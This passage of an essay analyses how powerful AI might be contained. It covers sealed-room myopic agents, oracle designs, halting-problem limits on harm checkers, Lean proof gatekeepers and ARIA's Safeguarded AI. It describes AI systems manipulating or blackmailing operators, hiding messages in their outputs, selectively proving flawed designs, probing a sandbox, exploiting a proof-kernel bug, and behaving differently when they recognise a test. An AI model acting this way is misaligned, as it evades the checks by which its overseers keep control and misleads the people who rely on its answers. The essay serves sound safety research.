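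The argument is theoretical, and Armstrong says it depends on how the oracles make decisions and on what other precautions people take. A commenter argues that making the oracles short-sighted wouldn't solve the problem, because each one predicts a world that contains the other's output.

If two oracles' answers each have an independent 1% chance of being erased, people will read the second answer in 99% of the cases where the first is erased. A firm can prevent this by having one random device erase all its oracles' answers together. It can't do the same for oracles that other companies run, and it may not know that they exist.

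### The operator inside the sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a setup in which the operator and the system exchange text, but the operator is sealed with the computer in a room that lets no information out. She types in rewards between 0 and 1. To leave, she presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens. Any steps remaining in the episode earn zero reward, and the next episode begins only when an operator returns and the door locks again.

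The agent in the room is "myopic", meaning that it chooses each action to maximise its reward in the current episode alone. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward for that episode. Taking over a power station next week would therefore add nothing to that reward. Persuading the operator to leave early would reduce its reward, and the loss could be up to 10 if ten steps were left.

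The sealed room eases the conflict between usefulness and safety. The bridge firm's one-word reply protects the engineer by withholding the explanation she wants. In the sealed room, the system can explain why a joint will fail, answer her objections and even persuade her completely, because she can't act outside while the system still has something to gain. She eventually leaves with everything she has read, so the system can still influence the world through her, but the design limits its reason to do so.

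The agent has to learn how its situation works, so in some episodes a human mentor chooses its actions. The agent calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn a lot. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's involvement falls towards zero, and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Sealing the room isn't enough, because the computer stores the rewards in memory that somebody could alter later. The agent might theorize that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is whatever number the memory finally holds. Both theories fit everything the agent has seen, as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that believed the second might persuade the operator to start something outside the room that later changed the stored number.

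Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour theories that need little memory during an episode. A theory using ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells cut that weight by a factor of about 1,000 if β = 0.5, and by a factor of 10 billion if β = 0.1. The agent can update its picture of the outside world between episodes without this penalty, so it can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut.

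They call a theory "benign" if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. Their theorem is that, as β approaches 0,

P(from some episode onwards, the agent's most probable theory is always benign) → 1

The theorem assumes that the room is sealed, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the agent's list of theories includes the true one. To meet the last condition, the agent would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, so nobody can build it as described.

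The most doubtful assumption is that any sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the truth does. It seems reasonable, because tracking the room and the outside world should take more memory than tracking the room alone. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that performed above the median and counted the units in its widest layer. The count was 8 for a task with three variables and 1,600 for one with 24.

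However, another task with 24 variables needed only 400, so size wasn't the only factor. They also didn't compare an environment with the same environment plus an outside world, which is the comparison the assumption is about. They present the result as preliminary.

The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe, and for any fixed β some chance of failure may remain. For the period before the agent becomes safe, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn that opening the door stops its reward long before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but a language model would already know a great deal about power stations, banks and people before it learned that opening the door stops its reward.

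### If the room leaks

Research on computer emissions shows that no real room blocks every signal. But in this design an outgoing signal does little harm by itself, because it gives the agent a reason to affect the outside world only if the effects can return before the episode ends.

Suppose the operator forgets to leave her phone outside. If the system could get a message to someone who then rang her and offered money for a high reward, events outside would affect its reward during the episode. The proof would also fail, because a perfectly accurate theory would have to model the caller while the door was shut. That would require the extra memory too, so the penalty would no longer favour theories that ignore the outside. Short episodes reduce this danger by leaving less time for a reply, but they also rule out long projects.

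### Harm without any motive

A system with no interest in the outside world can still cause a bridge to collapse if people rely on an answer that is convincing but wrong. The operator in the room rewards answers that convince her, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that correctness affects the reward only as far as she can recognise it. In research on political persuasion, training that made AI systems more persuasive also made them less accurate, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

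They don't regard such deception as a dangerous failure, because people can discover the mistake and try again. In the next episode, for example, a team could ask for the best argument that the proposed solution will fail. That is a reasonable reply if the danger is a system seizing power, but it is less reassuring to an engineer who may not discover her mistake until the bridge collapses.

The 2021 paper describes two variants meant to produce answers that are correct as well as convincing. In one, two systems argue opposite sides in front of the operator, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. In the other, the system gives its explanation, and the operator then estimates the probability of an event, such as a joint failing a test. The system aims to make her estimate as accurate as possible. It predicts the later record of what happened but treats that record as beyond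 its influence, so it has no reason to rig the test.

The system could also blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside the room unless she gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could carry out the threat only through her, so she could defeat it by leaving the room and doing nothing. But she would have to be sure that nothing she did afterwards was part of the system's plan.

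None of these rewards stops people from misusing a correct answer either. In an online discussion of oracles, one commenter imagined someone asking how to take over the world and getting an answer that worked.

### Does an oracle need goals?

In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues against the idea that a system would need no goals if it only answered questions. A powerful system of this kind, called an oracle, has to decide what to find out, how to reason and which of countless possible replies to give. Yudkowsky concludes that it needs at least the goal of answering questions, and that a powerful system could pursue even that goal disastrously. For example, a system whose goal was to answer as many questions as possible might fill the universe with tiny users asking easy ones.

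Yudkowsky also considers telling the system to have no effect on the world except through its answers. No physical machine could obey this. A spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. The designers would have to specify which effects count, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence might categorize the world quite differently than they do. He claims that building an oracle would require solving much of the problem it was supposed to avoid, but not that it is impossible.

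In the replies, one commenter expected the first oracles to be forecasters, which use past data to predict what comes next, and pointed out that it isn't easy to ask such a machine an open-ended question. Another objected that advice is a slow way to act, so a rival with robots would win. A third answered that researchers able to cooperate on making AI safe could also agree to build only oracles.

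The later designs by Armstrong and O'Rourke and by Cohen and colleagues answer the point about effects better. The system has a goal and may affect the world, but the designs are meant to ensure that it gains nothing by doing so. They therefore don't need to stop the hard drive from pulling on nearby objects. Yudkowsky's demand for precise definitions still applies, however, because Cohen and colleagues define a benign theory in terms of features of the real world but leave open how to describe the state of that world exactly.

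The word "oracle" also covers systems with very different aims. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* separates them by whether they account for the influence of their own forecasts, whether they consider later forecasts, and whether their reasoning goes beyond cause and effect. A firm that buys an "oracle" without knowing these three facts about it can't tell which of the arguments apply to that system.

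### Do trained models pursue their reward?

The proofs describe systems that by definition maximise a specified reward. Developers instead train language models by adjusting their weights so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. This doesn't ensure that the finished model aims at the reward, or only at the reward.

*Joint Scoring Rules* identifies a way for influence-seeking to arise in a forecasting model even if nobody ever rewarded it. Suppose a developer trains a model on records of past bank runs. A model disposed to report its estimate would give the same forecasts, and earn the same reward, as one disposed to give whatever answer will prove most accurate, because no forecast can change the past. Once a newspaper publishes the forecasts, the first model might forecast a 10% chance of a run and the second 100%, because publishing the higher number could cause the run. Much of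 a language model's training is similar, since it consists of predicting text that people have already written.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives no reason to assume that trained models will pursue only the reward their designers intended. The OpenAI model that kept looking for ways around its sandbox might have been pursuing its reward in an unintended way. It might equally have acquired the goal of finishing the task, or a habit of persistence. We can't tell which from the behaviour alone, but the difference matters in the sealed room. A pure reward-seeker would have no reason to influence what happens after the episode ends, but a model with the goal of finishing the task might use the operator to finish it after she left.

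The firm could test the model in simulated markets, where its forecasts move the results, and check whether it reports 6 or tries to bring about 10.5. But in 2025 experiments by Needham and colleagues, models could often tell tests from real use, so a model that reported 6 in the simulation might still behave differently when it recognised a real market.

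## Can a harmful answer be recognised before anyone acts on it?

If the firm can't tell what its system is aiming at, it could instead inspect each answer and block the harmful ones. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argued that no inspection procedure can get every case right. Their paper, published in a journal in 2021, is probably the best-known mathematical argument against containment.

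### Harm and the halting problem

The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts. The second program would run forever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if the prediction was "runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

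Alfonseca and colleagues then imagine a procedure, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D and always works out whether running R on D would harm people. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program T and input I, without knowing whether T will stop.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone by itself, so HaltHarm causes harm only if T stops.
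4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The result is "harmful" if T stops and "harmless" if T runs forever.

In symbols,

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T stops on I

Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system can run any program, takes the state of the world as input and has at least one harmful action available. They call such a system containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. That strategy would need Harm, so they conclude that containment is impossible in principle.

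They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. They infer that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* disputes this use of the theorem, arguing that it doesn't settle such questions for machines in general.

### What the theorem leaves open

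The result depends heavily on Alfonseca and colleagues' requirement that a strategy permit every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. A firm that may refuse anything it can't check has a much easier task. It could run its checker for an hour and reject whatever the checker hasn't approved by then. The theorem shows that any such filter will reject some harmless programs, but the firm may be willing to accept that.

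The theorem also covers all programs at once, so people can still settle individual cases. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of a "busy beaver", a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping, and no general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, nobody was sure which program with five internal states held the record, because nobody knew whether about 40 candidates would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof.

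Time limits also help. No method can predict for every program whether it will ever stop, but running a program for a billion steps shows whether it stops within that limit. Real computers also have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but checking every state a large computer could reach would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. Engineers already prove that some safety-critical programs, such as those for train scheduling, behave correctly, but the methods work only for restricted programs and inputs. They argue that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not operate under such restrictions. This is a fair objection to verifying the system itself, since nobody can prove much about what a large language model will do. But a firm can restrict what the system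 sends out without limiting how it reaches its answers.

Yampolskiy doubts that people can ever fully control advanced AI, and *On Controllability of AI* treats such limits as part of the evidence, which it draws from several fields. The objection is that a checker that can't judge every possible program may still be able to judge the one a firm wants to run. Yampolskiy could reply that a hostile system would choose outputs that the checker can't judge. But if the checker rejected all of those outputs, the system would only make itself less useful by choosing them.

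### Answers that carry their own check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works, no matter who found the numbers.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes a way round undecidability that relies on the difference between being safe and being provably safe. "This program never does harm" is a claim about every step the program will ever take, which logicians call a Π₁ claim. Running the program could refute it, but no number of harmless steps would confirm it. "A proof exists that this program never does harm" is a Σ₁ claim, which means it is only a claim that something exists. Anyone who has the proof can check it in finite time. An untrusted system can therefore be used to search for the proof, though the search may never end.

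Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is built for this kind of checking. The user states a theorem in Lean and supplies a proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from the rules. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines of code. The kernel keeps no memory between checks, uses no guesswork and always gives the same result for the same proof. The paper treats everything else in its patent-analysis system as untrusted, including the software that writes the proofs.

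According to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), human reviewers then need to check only whether the proof passed and whether its statement is the one people intended. A dishonest system could exploit the second check by proving a subtly easier statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests AI models on mathematical conjectures, guards against this with a checker called Comparator. People write the statement, and Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves that identical statement from permitted assumptions. It rechecks the whole proof in a separate sandbox without network access. The operators still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox.

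Such trust can be misplaced. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* reports that Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug in 2026 that an OpenAI model had helped find, and then three more that AI testing had revealed. An OpenAI agent used one of them to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Operators can reduce this danger by running a second, independently written checker, keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect, or proving the kernel correct.

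*Keel* (2026) takes the last of these approaches for a checker inside the Linux operating system. A program can come with a certificate showing that it is safe to run. Keel has proofs that its reasoning is sound and that its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input. The time bound would suit a firm that rejects whatever it can't check by a deadline. Keel's developers used AI tools to help write the proofs, but don't rely on those tools for correctness.

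Even a perfect kernel relies on the underlying mathematics being consistent, meaning that the rules of that mathematics never lead to a contradiction. Consistency is enough for us to trust a proof that a program never does harm. If the program did cause harm at its thousandth step, someone could prove this in the same mathematics by working through those thousand steps, which would contradict the original proof. No consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, so people have to take it on trust. Most mathematicians already do, and the risk is far smaller than that of trusting the system that wrote the proof.

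### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, but only about 42% of the main results had one, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

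OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, considered seven relevant and found that only one had a formal check.

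The share of main results with Lean versions was still about 42% in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A filter that released only results with Lean proofs would have held back more than half of the main results, many of them probably correct.

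Checking an answer can take less time than finding it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, the solution took about 88 hours to develop and 17 hours to formalise and verify.

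But a Lean check verifies only the Lean proof, and people mostly read the accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate the difference with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked the model to translate this proof into Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so the check did not reveal the error in the original.

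Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work, though they don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he believes the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

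A containment filter therefore has to treat the explanation separately from the proof. If a system sends out a valid Lean file with forty pages of prose, the kernel checks only the file, and the prose can contain errors or an argument for giving the system more access. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into Lean is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. That is another worst-case result, and people can still compare a particular paper with its code, as they did.

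An unchecked answer does less harm while it stays private, but fewer people can check it. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but kept all 1,147 pages private while five physicists examined them. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians object to such secrecy because it makes needless errors more likely.

### Letting only proved answers out

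*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) extends the idea from mathematics to actions in the physical world. Its approach has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions could affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, in that model, the system meets the specification or the probability of a violation is below some limit.

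As a containment rule, this would keep the AI system in its box and let out only designs, programs or plans that carry a valid proof. The world model needn't describe everything, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and use cautious estimates where those effects are uncertain.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, set out to build this in 2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple directed. ARIA called the arrangement a "gatekeeper", meaning software rather than a person. The agency hoped to demonstrate the method in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

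The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled an £18 million strand for developing specialised AI because general models had improved so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She has turned the programme's attention to making society more resilient.

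ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million in funding. They include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code used by millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects will finish. The programme ends in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because programmers can describe software far more completely than anyone can describe a city or a patient. An earlier American programme put formally verified software in a manned helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by testers. But verified software would mainly strengthen the barriers around an AI system. ARIA has stopped trying, at least for now, to persuade the world to release only those AI answers that come with proofs.

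### A proof about the bridge

The bridge firm could ask its system for a proof with every design. Consider a steel beam that runs across two 20-metre spans and rests on a pier in the middle. If q is the load per metre, L the length of each span and Z a measure of how well the beam's cross-section resists bending, the greatest bending stress is

σ = qL² / 8Z

With q = 30 kilonewtons per metre and Z = 0.006 cubic metres, the stress is 250 newtons per square millimetre. If the standard allows 355, the beam passes. A small trusted program can confirm this no matter who designed the beam.

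The calculation assumes that the pier stays where it is. If the ground gives way and the pier no longer supports the beam, the two spans become one of 40 metres, and the formula gives a stress of 1,000, nearly three times the limit. The original proof still contains no mistake, but it applies only to a bridge on firm ground. Only people who have drilled into the riverbed can say whether the ground under this bridge is firm.

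People must also set the standard by deciding how heavy a lorry and how high a flood the bridge must withstand, and how much risk of collapse is acceptable. London's Millennium Bridge would have met a standard that ignored the sideways force of pedestrians. Ammann expects this kind of work to become more important as AI produces more proofs, because trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions. She also wants monitors to compare the model with incoming observations. For example, a sensor could warn that a bridge's pier was sinking.

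*Proof-Carrying Evolution (2026)* divides the work similarly for flight control. Lean checks theorems about the controllers, while simulations and statistics stay outside the proof. In one case, ordinary computer rounding gives a limit of 10,000 steps where exact arithmetic requires 10,001, so the researchers now recheck every such limit with exact arithmetic.

Despite these gaps, proofs would greatly reduce how much the firm has to trust its system. In the earlier figures, rejecting a design cost 5, a collapse cost 100 and a tenth of designs were unsound. Suppose the system can prove 80% of the sound designs safe, and the firm rejects everything else. The firm then rejects 28% of all designs, so if the standard and the ground model are right, its expected cost is 0.28 × 5 = 1.4 per design. A hostile system could refuse to prove anything, but the firm would then pay 5 per design, as it would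 with no system.

Now suppose that 2% of all designs would pass the check and still collapse, because the ground model is wrong. If the system proves those as well, the expected cost rises to 3.3, which is still lower than with no system. But a hostile system able to identify the ground model's errors could prove only those designs, raising the expected cost to 6.9. The firm can reduce this risk by improving its ground surveys and by becoming suspicious when a system that should prove most designs proves only a few.

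### What a valid proof can't rule out

Most requests have no formal specification to check an answer against. Nobody has written down, in a form a program could test, what makes a letter to a client tactful or a research plan wise, and the same is true of most advice to a finance ministry. A filter that blocked every answer without a proof would therefore make a general-purpose chatbot almost useless. For some scientific models, Ammann suggests checking only that they are consistent, which is useful but much weaker than checking that they are correct.

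Correct answers can also do harm. Some encryption depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. A system that found the factors of the number a bank uses for encryption could prove its answer correct with a single multiplication, and a thief could use those factors to read the bank's messages. The specification would have to cover what people may do with an answer as well as whether it is true, and no proof about the number can establish how people will use its factors.

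A system can also hide a message in its choice among many correct answers. The firm can prevent most of this by keeping the proof inside the box and letting the checker send the engineers only the word "sound" once it has verified the calculation. This improves on the original bridge server, but it suits a building firm better than mathematicians, who want to read the proof and learn from it.

### Checkable and reversible questions

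Without a proof, operators can still choose their questions carefully. In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advise preferring questions whose answers people can check and whose consequences they can reverse. The firm could ask which joint to test next, because a laboratory can load the joint until it breaks and the firm can abandon a bad idea. It should be far more cautious about asking whether to demolish an old bridge, because demolition cannot be reversed.

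Sometimes the firm can make a decision more reversible. Suppose it loads each new bridge with weights before opening it to traffic, and a failure at that stage costs 20 instead of 100. Believing a system that inverts every answer would then cost 6.5 per design, down from 14.5. But the firm could now build every design without consulting the system at an expected cost of 2 per design, so a truthful answer saves it 1.5 instead of 4.5. The firm could often have managed without the answers to the questions that are safest to ask.

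The load test would also miss any fault that develops slowly, and the firm could put the same joint into a hundred other bridges before the first one failed.
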